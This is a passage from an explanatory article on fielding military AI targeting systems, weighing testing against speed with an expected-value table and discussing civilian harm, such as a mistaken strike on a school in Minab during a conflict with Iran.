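| Decision | 80% chance that it is good | 60% chance that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Test first, then field it if it is good | 29 | 22 |
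| Field it now and test at the same time | 32 | 17 |
| Field it now without testing | 14 | −19 |

Fielding the system during the test is slightly better than waiting if the system is probably good, but waiting is better when there is more doubt. The two choices are equal when the chance that the system is good is about 71 percent. Fielding without testing is the worst choice in both columns, because a bad system stays in use all year. The argument for speed therefore supports running tests during early use, with a firm commitment to withdraw a system that fails, rather than cutting the tests.

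These sums count all lives equally, regardless of who bears the risk. Fielding a system sooner may mainly protect a force's own troops, while mistaken strikes kill civilians who had no say in the decision. A force can't lawfully excuse an attack on a school by pointing to soldiers it saved elsewhere.

The benefit of speed is also easy to overstate. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Hegseth named the project to build his new drone command after Agincourt, where English longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415, but Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

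Speed matters most against targets that move or shoot. A missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, and a crew under attack may have less than one minute to respond. But the White House's count of targets in Iran included 1,450 from the country's industrial base, and factories stay in place. Attackers may still want to strike some buildings early, while they have surprise. That is a reason to check the target list before the war begins, when taking a new photograph doesn't delay a strike. The school in Minab had been there for about ten years, so a check before the war could have found it.
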